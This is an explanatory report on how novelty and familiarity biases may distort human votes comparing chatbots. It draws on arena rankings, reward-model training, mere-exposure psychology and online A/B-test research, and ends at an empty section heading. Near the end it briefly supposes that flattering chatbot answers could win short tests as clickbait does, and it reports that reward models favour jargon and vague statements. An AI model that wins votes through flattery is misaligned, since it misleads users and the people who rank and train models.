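# Novelty and familiarity biases in human preference comparisons of chatbots

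## How people compare chatbots, and the two suspected biases

People often judge chatbots by pairwise comparison, in which someone types a prompt, reads two answers to it and says which is better. A rater is anyone whose comparisons a company or researcher records, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user of the product. Pairwise comparison is popular partly because many chatbot tasks, such as writing a wedding speech, have no correct answer to check the output against.

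Two biases may distort how people compare chatbots. A rater may favour an answer because it feels fresh compared with the chatbots they already know (novelty bias) or because it reads like a typical chatbot answer (familiarity bias). Neither quality makes the answer better, but public rankings and the training of new models both use these votes, so any bias in the votes affects both.

### From a prompt to a vote

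An arena is a public site where people vote between answers from two unnamed models, and the site ranks the models by those votes. The best known is Arena, which the research organisation LMSYS launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that the site asks for comparisons instead of scores because it is much easier to ask people which of two answers is better than to get a large crowd of strangers to follow one grading rubric.

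The visitor writes their own prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The site then draws new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). A regular visitor therefore uses many models, most of them briefly.

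The site's original design lets visitors vote that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) counted almost 1.8 million blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Ties made up 18.7%, "both are bad" 17.0%, and votes for a winner a little under two thirds. Unlike the other votes, a "both are bad" vote depends on the voter's own standard for an acceptable answer. Chen and colleagues treat that standard as a threshold, with the voter rejecting both answers if even the better one falls below it. The threshold can therefore rise, producing more "both are bad" votes, without changing which answer the voter prefers.

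Visitors can also choose two models by name and compare them, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, the site doesn't count those votes towards the ranking, or any cast once the names are visible. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mention a model or its developer, because otherwise a visitor could just ask a model who made it.

Arena uses the votes to rank models, and on 22 November 2026 its ranking listed 427 text models based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). It also passes some of the feedback to developers for training better models, according to its *How It Works*. Developers commission their own comparisons from paid annotators as well.

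### From votes to ratings

A ranking needs one number for each model, while the votes supply only wins and losses between pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, gets from one to the other. It gives each chatbot a strength score s and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

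Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If A usually beats C, and C usually beats B, A will score higher than B, even if voters never compared A and B directly.

Arenas report the resulting Bradley–Terry ratings in Elo points, the scale of chess ratings, on which a gap of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. For a win probability P the conversion is

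gap in Elo points = 400 × log10(P / (1 − P))

so a model that wins 64% of its votes against a rival sits about 100 points above it. Arena describes the step as multiplying the fitted scores by 400 and adding 1000. That is right for scores in base-10 logarithms; scores from the formula above are in natural logarithms and need a factor of 400/ln 10, about 174. The added 1000 makes no difference to any prediction.

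LMSYS at first used the updating rule from chess, which gives recent games more weight because players improve and decline. Its blog post *Chatbot Arena* explains that it switched to Bradley–Terry because most chatbots don't change after release, so the order of the votes should not matter. This reasoning is sound for the chatbots, but the method also requires voters' preferences to stay the same. If voters enjoy a new model's manner in its first week but have tired of it by the tenth, Bradley–Terry produces an average rating that doesn't match their preferences in either period.

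LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, which pulls ratings closer together. In Arena's overall table of mid-November 2026, 19 points separated first place from fourth. In the version that leaves out ties, the gap was 24 points.

### From votes to reward models

Developers train a reward model on human comparisons so that it can score answers without a human. They usually start with a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Each training example consists of a prompt, the answer the rater chose and the answer the rater rejected. The model scores both answers, and the Bradley–Terry formula, applied here to individual answers, converts the difference between the scores into the probability of the rater's choice. Training adjusts the model to make that choice more probable by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),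 where r is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Developers then have a chatbot answer many prompts, score its answers with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot towards the kind of answer that scores well.

A reward model of this kind takes in only text, so it has no information on how many chatbots the rater had read before or whether a style was new that month. If newness swayed the rater, the model learns to score the wording itself higher, and it continues to do so after the newness has worn off.

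Reward models do not reproduce their raters' preferences exactly, either. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the choices of four reward models with those of people, on answers altered to have more of a particular feature, such as structure or jargon. The models' choices were closest to people's on structure, where they differed by about 15%. The models chose answers with jargon or vague statements considerably more often than people did. A mild preference among raters could therefore become a strong one in the finished chatbot.

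### What counts as novelty or familiarity

Suppose two groups of raters compare the same two answers, A and B, and differ only in that one group has spent a month using chatbots that write like A. Quality cannot explain a difference in how often the groups prefer A, because both read the same answers. If the group new to A's style prefers A more often, and its extra liking fades as it reads more of that style, the difference is a novelty effect. If the group used to the style prefers A more often, the difference is familiarity bias.

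The two biases have opposite effects, and one person may have both. They could cancel out, so a study that finds no overall effect of exposure does not necessarily rule out either one.

A familiar layout can really be better for a regular user, who finds the summary at once because it is always in the same place. This benefit has some relevance for a developer deciding what to give its existing customers. It is less relevant to a public ranking, which people who use other chatbots, or none, will also consult. The benefit counts as familiarity under the definition because it comes from the reader's history, and another reader of the same answer would not get it.

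A novelty effect is probably hardest to distinguish from real improvement, since the newest models are usually among the best. Chen and colleagues calculate that a model drawn from the arena's August 2024 comparisons would be expected to score about 78% against one drawn from its May 2023 comparisons. A new model's early wins are therefore expected even without bias. One remedy is to track a frozen pair, two models whose versions do not change. If the verdicts on them change, the cause must be the voters, the prompts or the site.

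Position effects are preferences for the answer on one side, or for the one that comes first, regardless of content. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the left-hand answer, and the company added a term to the Bradley–Terry fit to account for this. A rater could show this bias on the first day of using any chatbot, so it isn't evidence of a novelty or familiarity bias.

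HSE, a Russian university, describes an experiment in which participants judged answers to popular questions, some written by people and some by chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Participants who did not know the source were more likely to prefer the chatbots' answers. Once they knew which answers came from AI, their preferences moved markedly towards the human ones. The labels identified answers only as AI or human, not by brand, but a famous developer's name could plausibly sway a vote in a similar way.

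A preference for long or heavily formatted answers is hard to classify because many chatbots write that way. Raters may like bullet points because chatbots have made them familiar, or because lists are easy to scan. The preference counts as familiarity bias only if it depends on exposure to such answers. Arena's style control adds differences in length, headers and lists to the rating model. This adjusts for the preference whatever its cause.

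The word "primacy" has two meanings in this area, which causes some confusion. Psychologists use it for the advantage of whatever comes first in a sequence, which is a position effect in the terms above. Analysts of online experiments use it for the initial disadvantage of a changed product, which shrinks as users learn to use it. In the sections below, "primacy effect" has only this second meaning.

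### What a small bias does to a ranking

If newness raises a model's share of the vote against an equally good rival from 50% to 52%, its rating rises by 400 × log10(0.52/0.48), or about 14 Elo points. That is enough to move it above any model less than 14 points ahead, and many models are that close. On Arena's ranking of 22 November 2026, the model in fifth place had 1,507 points and the model in fourteenth place had 1,494. A 14-point rise would have moved the fourteenth model past the nine models ranked fifth to thirteenth.

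For a bias of this size, the figure is closer to an upper limit than a prediction. If a fifth of the votes are ties, each worth half a win, and newness affects only the other votes, the new model's share is 0.8 × 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 51.6% and the gain drops to 11 points. If instead the effect lasts only for the first quarter of the model's votes, it adds between 3 and 4 points to the rating calculated from all of them. When both models are equally new, the advantage cancels out.

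Collecting more votes does not correct a bias that voters share. In its mid-November table, Arena gave a margin of ±10 points for a model with 4,273 votes and ±3 points for one with 84,375. These margins account only for random variation, so if voters share a bias, more votes narrow the margin around a wrong rating.

### What hiding the names leaves in place

Arenas withhold models' names to keep reputation out of the vote, but voters still see the writing, which can contain clues to its source. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to identify whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek wrote a text, and found high accuracy for every combination of the five. One classifier separated the output of a base model, which has learned only to predict text, from that of its instruction-trained version with 96.8% accuracy. Models from the same family were harder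 to separate, with 85.5% accuracy for the easiest pair.

Readers may well be worse than software at identifying a chatbot's developer from its writing. But familiarity bias only requires the phrasing to feel usual, even if the rater can't name the developer. If the rater does recognise the developer's style, the developer's reputation can also influence the vote, so it is not fully blind.

Arena found a hint of something like this in its converted chats. Besides preferring the left-hand side, voters favored models from the same developer as the earlier turns of the conversation. They may have grown used to that developer's style. A model may also continue a related model's text more smoothly than an unrelated model's, in which case its answer was better. The votes alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

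To tell whether either bias affected the votes, we would need to know what the voters had read before and have some assurance that the answers were equally good. The same applies to laboratory studies, product experiments and trials lasting weeks. Researchers need to measure the raters' earlier exposure or, better, assign it, and hold the quality of the answers fixed while exposure varies.

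## Laboratory findings on repeated exposure and easy reading

Laboratory psychologists control prior exposure by showing each participant some items often and others rarely, and by varying which items are shown often from one participant to the next. Most of the items have been things like made-up words or photographs of strangers, so the results are much better evidence about the effects of exposure than about chatbots.

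### Mere exposure

The mere exposure effect is the tendency to like something more because one has encountered it before. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) proposed that repetition is enough to produce it, without any reward. He tested this on 72 people with twelve nonsense words, which he passed off as Turkish. Each person saw two of the words 25 times, two 10 times, two 5 times, two twice, two once and two not at all. Each showing lasted about two seconds, and the person read the word aloud. He then told them that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad each meaning was, from 0 (bad) to 6 (good). Unseen words averaged 2.56, and words seen 25 times averaged 3.61.

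Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that participants only looked at, because people might have found the repeated words easier to pronounce. Ratings of the characters rose with exposure from 2.67 to 3.78. When he used yearbook photographs and asked participants how much they might like the man pictured, ratings rose from 2.79 to 3.61.

Liking rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so the first few exposures add the most. Going from 1 exposure to 25 raises the base-10 logarithm by about 1.4, while going from 1,000 to 1,025 raises it by about 0.01. Two other researchers had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words up to ten times. Zajonc used this reasoning to explain their result, since their participants had already encountered those words perhaps a thousand times.

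One earlier experiment that Zajonc describes closely resembles an arena vote. Becknell, Wilson and Baird showed women slides of nonsense syllables, each between one and ten times, then offered them pairs of boxes of nylon stockings branded with the syllables. The women tended to choose the brand they had seen more often.

Bornstein (1989), in *Exposure and Affect*, reviewed the two decades of experiments that followed. The overall correlation between exposure and liking was 0.26, which is moderate for a psychological effect but would be huge on a chatbot leaderboard. If the same correlation held for two equally good chatbots, one familiar and one not, and liking followed a bell curve, the familiar one would win about 65% of votes. That is a lead of just over 100 Elo points, though nobody has measured such a lead from familiarity.

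Later work changed the picture of what happens as exposures pile up. In 2017 Montoya and colleagues pooled 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rises and then falls:

liking = a + b·n − c·n²

where n is the number of exposures and b and c are positive, so that liking peaks at n = b/(2c). They found this shape for every kind of visual item but not for sounds, and concluded that no existing theory accounts for the results. The peak has no fixed position. According to *Headlines win elections*, a study of how invented news media affect voting, about 10 presentations tend to give a reliable effect, while for some kinds of item the effect reverses, especially from 30 upwards.

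Repeated exposure doesn't always increase liking. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports on a team that found no such effect for faces, even though Zajonc had used faces himself. The team suspected that people are reluctant to say they dislike someone from a photograph. *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* didn't find the effect for painted portraits either, though it had only 24 participants.

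Liking may also depend less on how often people have seen something than on how often they have seen it relative to other things. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, varied the two separately. When an item appeared nine times, people liked it more if the other items had appeared less often than if they had appeared more often. The absolute number of exposures had no significant effect. If this holds for chatbots, reading a thousand answers from each of ten models should not make someone favour any of them, but reading a thousand from one model and ten from another might make them favour the first.

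### Easy reading

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes something in. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, argue that this ease feels pleasant and that people attribute the pleasure to the thing itself. Repetition makes things easier to process, but so do sharp contrast and symmetry. On this theory, people should like things that are easy to process more, even at first sight.

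One experiment tested this with slightly blurred pictures of everyday objects, flashing an outline before each picture too briefly for anyone to notice. When the outline matched the picture, people recognised the object faster and liked the picture more. In a later experiment, Winkielman and Fazendeiro showed a word before each picture. People liked a picture best after its own name ("dog" before a dog), less after a related word ("key" before a lock) and least after an unrelated one ("snow" before a desk). Winkielman and Cacioppo recorded facial muscle activity and found that pictures that were easy to process raised activity in the smiling muscle within three seconds, before anyone had given a rating.

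People also use ease as a cue to truth, according to experiments that Reber and colleagues cite. This could matter for chatbots, since raters often can't check the facts in their answers and may trust whichever answer reads more smoothly.

Fluency makes it hard to separate familiarity bias from quality. Short, plain sentences are easy for everybody, and being easy to follow is part of what makes an explanation good. Only the extra ease that comes from having read many similar answers is familiarity bias. Typicality, the probability of a text under a base model, has a similar problem as a measure of familiar wording, because wording may be common for good reasons. Zajonc faced the same problem with 154 pairs of opposites, such as "better" and "worse". In 126 of them, the word that students preferred was also the more common one in print. The correlation doesn't show whether people like words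 because they see them often or write more about things they like.

### Boredom

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who studied curiosity and art, explained the rise and fall of liking by two opposing processes. As people get used to a new thing, it becomes less threatening and they like it more, but with further repetition they get bored. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* adds that boredom may come sooner with simple things, because people learn them faster. Berlyne described a similar rise and fall for complexity, with people liking moderately complex things best.

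Boredom can drive choices. In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, participants repeatedly chose between two options. In the version with sounds, one option always produced the same sound and the other drew on a library of 300. Within a few tens of choices, people were avoiding the monotonous option about 80% of the time.

But they were choosing what to hear next, which is different from judging what is better. Zajonc cites work by Harrison, who measured how much one group of people explored various items and how much another group liked them. The correlations were between −0.60 and −0.69, so the most explored items were generally the least liked. A rush of users to a new chatbot is therefore weak evidence that they prefer its answers.

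The evidence for Berlyne's curves is mixed. *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* tested the prediction that people would tire of simple music and grow to like complex music, but listeners came to like both more. Marin, Lampatz and colleagues write in *Berlyne Revisited* that converging evidence for the complexity curve is still missing. *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings* makes a criticism that is probably more damaging, which is that nobody can determine where the peak lies. The theory is therefore hard to refute, because any rise in liking can be placed before the peak and any fall after it.

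### Judging against past experience

Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory is about standards. People judge a thing by how far it lies from the average of comparable things they have met, which Helson called the adaptation level. If x is an answer's value on some scale and A is the rater's average, then

judgment = k(x − A)

where k is a positive constant. Take two answers worth 6 and 7. To a rater whose past answers averaged 5, they are worth +1 and +2, and both seem good. To a rater used to 8 they are worth −2 and −1, and both seem poor. The second answer leads by one point in either case, because A cancels out when a rater compares two answers:

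k(x₂ − A) − k(x₁ − A) = k(x₂ − x₁)

The theory therefore gives one reason why a voter's threshold for "both are bad" might rise. In a rival account, range–frequency theory, an item's rating also depends on its rank among past items. Rank can widen or narrow the gap between the ratings of two answers, but it can't make the worse answer rate higher.

The cancellation fails for qualities that people want in a normal amount, and adaptation then produces a familiarity bias. If "normal length" means the average length of past answers, a rater used to 400 words will choose a 350-word answer over a 150-word one, and a rater used to 150 words will choose the shorter one.

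### Predictions for three raters

Suppose a newcomer, an annotator and a daily user each compare two equally good answers. The newcomer and the annotator see one answer in a common chatbot style and one in an unusual style. The daily user sees one in the style of the model they use and one in the style of a rival model.

| Theory | Newcomer to chatbots | Daily user of one model | Annotator who has read thousands of answers |
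|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Prefers whichever is closer to ordinary human writing | Prefers their own model's style | Prefers the common style |
| Processing fluency | Prefers whichever is clearer at first sight | Prefers their own model's style | Prefers the common style if the unusual one is harder to read |
| Berlyne's account | Prefers the less strange answer | Prefers their own model's style before the peak, the rival's after it | Probably prefers the unusual style |
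| Adaptation level | Has no preference; accepts or rejects both by the standard of human writing | Has no preference; rejects both if their own model usually does better | Has no preference; rejects both if past answers were usually better |

None of these theories predicts that newcomers will favour an answer because it is strange. If anything, newcomers should have a stronger preference for familiar answers, since people especially enjoy familiar things when they feel uncertain, according to research cited in *Stimulus Threat and Exposure Context Modulate the Effect of Mere Exposure*. A novelty effect depends on people already being bored with something else, so it is more likely among experienced users.

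The logarithmic curve gives a rough forecast of how a daily user's bias towards their own model will change. If they have read 1,000 answers from that model and 10 from a rival, the gap in exposure is log10(1000/10) = 2 units. By the time they have read 100 from the rival, the gap is about 1, so the familiar model has lost half its advantage. A user who is bored with their own model should instead favour the rival at first, then lose interest as it too becomes routine. Both theories predict that the bias shrinks with use, so only its initial direction distinguishes them.

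The sharpest conflict is over annotators, because mere exposure pulls them towards the common style while boredom pulls them towards the unusual one. The limited evidence favours boredom, because annotators judge as they read. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* notes that mere exposure experiments usually show the items first and ask for ratings afterwards. In studies where people rate continuously, ratings have tended to fall. In the portrait study, people who only looked at the pictures showed no change in liking, but people who evaluated them repeatedly came to favour the more challenging ones.

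Most chatbot comparisons fall between complete novelty and complete familiarity, since a new chatbot usually writes much like the old ones. *Visual exploration in adults* describes three models, including Berlyne's, that predict a preference for partly familiar things. If these models are right, a new chatbot that changed its predecessor's style only a little might benefit from both novelty and familiarity biases.

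### From nonsense words to chatbot answers

Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, applied twenty biases from psychology to how people read machine-learned rules, and said that experiments on that task were still needed. The same caution applies to using laboratory findings on repeated exposure and easy reading to explain how people compare chatbots.

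The most basic difference between these experiments and chatbot use is that laboratory participants encountered the same item repeatedly, while chatbot users almost never read the same answer twice, although the style recurs. Zajonc left open whether exposure to one thing increases liking for similar things, and later results are mixed. In *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, people rated how well formed sentences were, and the same constructions recurred. Ratings rose by about half a point on a 7-point scale early on and then levelled off. The paper lists mere exposure as one possible explanation. In *Changing the Tune*, the more often listeners heard music expressing one emotion, the less they liked it, and after eight presentations they preferred music with the contrasting emotion. The sentence study is closer to chatbot comparisons in its material, since it used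 language, but only the music study asked what people liked.

Chatbot answers can also reward users, such as by fixing a spreadsheet, or punish them, such as by inventing a reference. Zajonc's hypothesis covers exposure without reward or punishment, and he expected reward to strengthen attraction and unpleasant events to strengthen avoidance. Daily users may therefore come to like the style of a good model and dislike the style of a poor one, whereas mere exposure would make them like both. Month-long chatbot trials, in which people get real help, mix exposure with reward.

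The effect of familiarity may also depend on how good the answers are. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell the same odours in several sessions. Neutral and mildly pleasant odours became more pleasant to them, while unpleasant and very pleasant ones did not change. If chatbot answers behave like odours, which is a large assumption, familiarity would help passable answers but do little for excellent or useless ones.

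People can discount a feeling once they have another explanation for it. Winkielman and Fazendeiro repeated their word-and-picture experiment with music playing, and told some participants that the music might affect how they felt about the pictures. Those participants no longer preferred the easier pictures, but participants told that the music might affect how easily things came to mind still did. A researcher could similarly warn half of a group of chatbot raters that a familiar style may feel pleasant for reasons unrelated to the answer. If the warning weakened their preference for that style, it would suggest that the feeling had influenced their votes, in addition to any usefulness of a familiar layout.

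## Novelty and primacy effects in online product experiments

Online companies run experiments on products that people rely on, unlike the nonsense words and photographs used in laboratory studies. These experiments often include hundreds of thousands of users, and the companies can track how the response to a change develops over weeks.

### Why a measured effect changes

In an A/B test, a company splits its users at random into a control group, which keeps the existing product (A), and a treatment group, which gets the same product with one change (B). Each user gets the same version on every visit (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023, *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*). The company then compares the groups' averages on a metric such as clicks per user. Holidays and rivals' launches affect both groups, so any difference larger than chance would produce should come from the change.

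The size of that difference can depend on when the company measures it. Microsoft made the Hotmail link on its MSN home page open in a new tab. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports a strong novelty effect, probably because surprised users tried the link several times. The effect shrank but stayed positive, and Microsoft kept the change.

Other novelty effects cause no lasting change in behaviour. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a four-week test in Microsoft's Edge browser, which lists a user's favourite sites on each new tab. Some users with an empty slot in the list saw a one-time message asking them to add a site. Clicks on the list rose by 2.07% overall, but the analysts found a large increase during the visit with the message and no significant change afterwards.

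Primacy effects run the other way, for instance when a redesign slows experienced users until they learn the new layout.

An effect can also fade because users were confused at first, rather than because they tired of something they liked. In another Microsoft test, a button that opened a desktop mail app replaced the Outlook.com button on the MSN home page. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button beside it rose by 27%. The mail button's gain then dropped rapidly from day to day. Dmitriev and colleagues believe that confused users kept clicking because the button no longer took them to Outlook.com, and may have tried the button beside it to see whether other buttons still worked. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying more people.

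### Estimating what users have learned

Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, use the term "user learning" for changes in the response to a product that come from experience with it, and count the mail button among their examples of novelty. They estimate learning from an ordinary A/B test. Their model assumes that the average metric in period t is

control: α + β(t)

treatment: α + β(t) + τ + δ(t)

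where α is a baseline, β(t) is whatever affects everybody in that period, τ is the initial effect of the change, and δ(t) is what users have learned since the first period. By definition δ(1) = 0. If C(t) and T(t) are the averages that the company observes in the control and treatment groups, the estimate of learning is

δ(t) = (T(t) − T(1)) − (C(t) − C(1))

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences. The treatment group's average changes by β(t) − β(1) + δ(t) and the control group's by β(t) − β(1), so subtracting the control group's change from the treatment group's leaves δ(t).

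Suppose a new button initially raises weekly clicks per user by 2.0. Of that increase, 0.4 is permanent and the other 1.6 halves every week.

| Week | Control clicks | Treatment clicks | Lift that week | Learning since week 1 | Average lift so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 12.2 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 1.15 |

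The treatment group clicks more in week 2 than in week 1, even though the novelty is already wearing off, because week 2 is busier for everyone. The control group's clicks rise by 1.0 over the same period. Subtracting that rise from the treatment group's gives an estimated change in the treatment effect of (12.2 − 12.0) − (11.0 − 10.0) = −0.8 clicks. A company that reported the four-week average would announce a lift of 1.15 clicks, nearly three times the 0.4 that will last.

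Analysts predict the lasting effect before the fading is over by fitting an exponential curve to the learning estimates and finding where it levels out. In the example, the curve levels out at −1.6, so the predicted lasting effect is 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4.

The method's most important assumption is that, apart from learning, the change has the same effect in every period. If a feature is more useful at weekends and the test starts on a Monday, Saturday's larger lift will look like learning. Sadeghi and colleagues consider large errors of this kind rare. The method also assumes that people stay in their groups, but someone who deletes their browser's cookies may come back as a new user in the other group. Finally, it assumes that users don't influence one another, which is doubtful for a new chatbot because people talk about it so much.

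Sadeghi and colleagues' main example is an experiment on a Microsoft application with about 300,000 users in each group. The first time users in the treatment group opened the application after an update, they saw a special page about what had changed. The control group saw the regular page with a notification in the corner. On later launches both groups saw the regular page. The treatment group had 5.07% fewer views of the regular page over the first three days and 3.11% fewer over week 1. The differences of 1.54% in week 2 and 1.23% in week 3 were not statistically significant. The estimator detected learning in the first week and none after that, and Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that the change had no long-term impact on page views.

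However, this effect would probably have faded even if users had learned nothing, because the special page replaced one view of the regular page, and that missing view mattered less as people kept opening the application. The estimator detects any change in the effect over time but does not identify its cause.

Grouping users by how many days they have used the new version can be misleading too. Users who have reached their fifth day are likely to be the most loyal. If loyal users respond differently from the start, the effect will seem to change with exposure even though no individual's response has changed. Kohavi and Longbotham similarly warn about analysing only people who have been active for a long time, such as two months.

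### Comparing people with different exposure

Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied whether the ads people see on Google's results pages change how willing they are to click on ads later. They call a decline "ads blindness" and an increase "ads sightedness". This learned change was often much smaller than the immediate effect of showing different ads, which shifted with the seasons and with other updates. The researchers found it basically impossible to correct for these shifts with a statistical model, so they measured learning by changing the experiment's design.

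One solution was to stop the treatment and show both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference had to come from what the groups had seen before. But researchers could go months without an intermediate result.

They therefore added a second group. The first group saw the changed ads throughout the experiment. The second group saw the same ads but was a new random sample each day, from a large pool of people who otherwise saw the ordinary ads. Only the first group had much experience of the changed ads, so a difference between the two groups' clicks on the same day measured the effect of that experience.

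In the button example, people who first saw the button in week 4 would make 12.0 clicks, which is the control group's 10.0 plus the initial lift of 2.0. People who had used it since week 1 would make 10.6. The difference is −1.4, the same as before. This comparison would still be correct if the button were especially useful in week 4, because both groups would benefit.

In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, with about the same learning rate for all ten. Whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads people had previously viewed or clicked on, including the quality of the pages those ads led to.

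Google acted on the findings in 2011 by changing the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Extra ads had looked profitable in short tests because the tests ended before users had learned to ignore them.

A fading response can reflect good judgment. In the ad studies, people who clicked less after seeing poor ads had learned that the ads were poor. Users may likewise cool towards a chatbot because its confident answers keep turning out to be wrong. Comparing exposure groups can show that experience caused the change, but it can't separate a novelty effect from the slow discovery of poor quality unless quality is equal.

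Researchers disagree about which of the two methods is more precise. Sadeghi and colleagues argue for difference-in-differences because it divides users into only two groups, while an exposure design needs a new group for each period. In their simulation of a 14-day test, the standard error for the size of the initial effect was 0.049 with difference-in-differences and 0.105 with exposure groups. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, found the opposite in their simulations, where confidence intervals averaged 1.08 wide for difference-in-differences and 0.76 for exposure groups. This is probably because their users joined throughout the test, and difference-in-differences ignored everyone who joined after the start. Their own method, which combines every comparison between earlier and later arrivals, reduced the width to 0.38.

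### Trends that come from averaging

Kohavi and colleagues think that most suspected novelty and primacy effects are statistical artefacts. They show a graph of the first four days of a Microsoft A/A test, in which both groups receive the same product. The measured effect begins below zero and climbs so steadily that a straight line through the points would cross zero the next day. The trend could not have come from users getting used to a change, though a team testing a new feature might well have read it that way.

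The trend appeared because each point on the graph was an average of all the data up to that day. Suppose a change has no effect and the first day's result is unusually low by chance:

| Day | Difference that day | Average difference so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2% | −1.2% |
| 2 | +0.2% | −0.5% |
| 3 | +0.1% | −0.3% |
| 4 | +0.1% | −0.2% |

The running average rises every day, as it would with a primacy effect, but the daily figures show one bad day followed by three ordinary ones. If the first day had been unusually good, the running average would have fallen in a way that looked convincingly like a novelty effect.

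Such starts are common because the first averages are based on so little data. If equal numbers of new users arrive each day, the random error in the running average after d days is proportional to 1/√d, so it is about 4.6 (√21) times as large after one day as after 21 days. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that when the true effect is zero, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% range for a 21-day experiment, and the two-day average has a 55% chance.

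Looking at daily figures removes the smooth curve, but an unusual first day can still distort the estimate. The difference-in-differences formula uses the first period as its baseline, so in this example it would estimate learning of 0.1 − (−1.2) = +1.3 points by day 4. Such errors average out across all experiments, and the analyst should be able to see from the confidence interval that +1.3 could be chance. But if a company only investigates experiments with a striking first day, it will overestimate how much effects fade, because unusually good days tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

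Kohavi and colleagues accept that some novelty effects are real, including the one for the Hotmail link, and they don't count how many suspected cases were false. They found no Microsoft experiment in which these effects turned a significant result into a significant result in the opposite direction.

More recent evidence suggests that fading is common but seldom reverses a decision. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most agreed that effects often change in size after the first few days, but they disagreed about how often this would change a company's decision. In a Pinterest experiment, notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. In 95% of 200 tests reviewed at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the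 decision after two months.

The experts named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook switched off parts of its ranking that counted against clickbait and similar material for one group of users. Those users were more active after one month but less active after two years. Chatbot answers are content, so changes to their style may be more like these cases than like adding a new button. Flattering answers might do well in a short test for the same reason clickbait does, though neither experiment involved a chatbot.

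### Checks that still work

Some methods of detecting novelty and primacy effects remain usable despite Kohavi and colleagues' criticism. One is to analyse only new users. They have no habits from the old version, so the change can't surprise them or slow them down. If an effect fades among returning users but stays steady among new ones, novelty is a plausible explanation, though the difference could also arise because new users want different things from the product.

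Plotting each day's effect separately, with its margin of error, is also informative. Separating first visits from later ones is often better, since people join an experiment on different dates. Dmitriev and colleagues separated visits this way and found that the Edge message had no lasting benefit.

Some companies ignore the first few days or the first week of data. This removes most short-lived novelty effects, but a difference between groups that takes months to settle will still distort the result. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 21-month experiment that assigned almost 35 million listeners of Pandora, a music service, to nine groups with different amounts of advertising. According to Sigerson and colleagues, its effects after one year could be more than double those after two months.

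Long-running holdout groups, which keep the old version after everybody else has moved to the new one, can capture such slow changes. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook also has a group that receives none of the changes it is testing. This lets the company measure their combined effect, but not which change was responsible. A holdout for a single change is easier to interpret, as long as the company leaves that change alone. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies often keep improving the new version during a long experiment, so its users never have a fixed product to get used to.

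Users' past experience can also affect the results of the next experiment. After a 47-day test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, Kohavi and colleagues kept tracking the same groups with the treatment switched off. The groups behaved differently until about the third week. After a bug that gave users a very bad experience, the groups had not fully recovered three months later. Chatbot users may likewise bring expectations from a previous model to a new one, so a trial of a few days could partly measure their experience of the old model.

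### From clicks to votes

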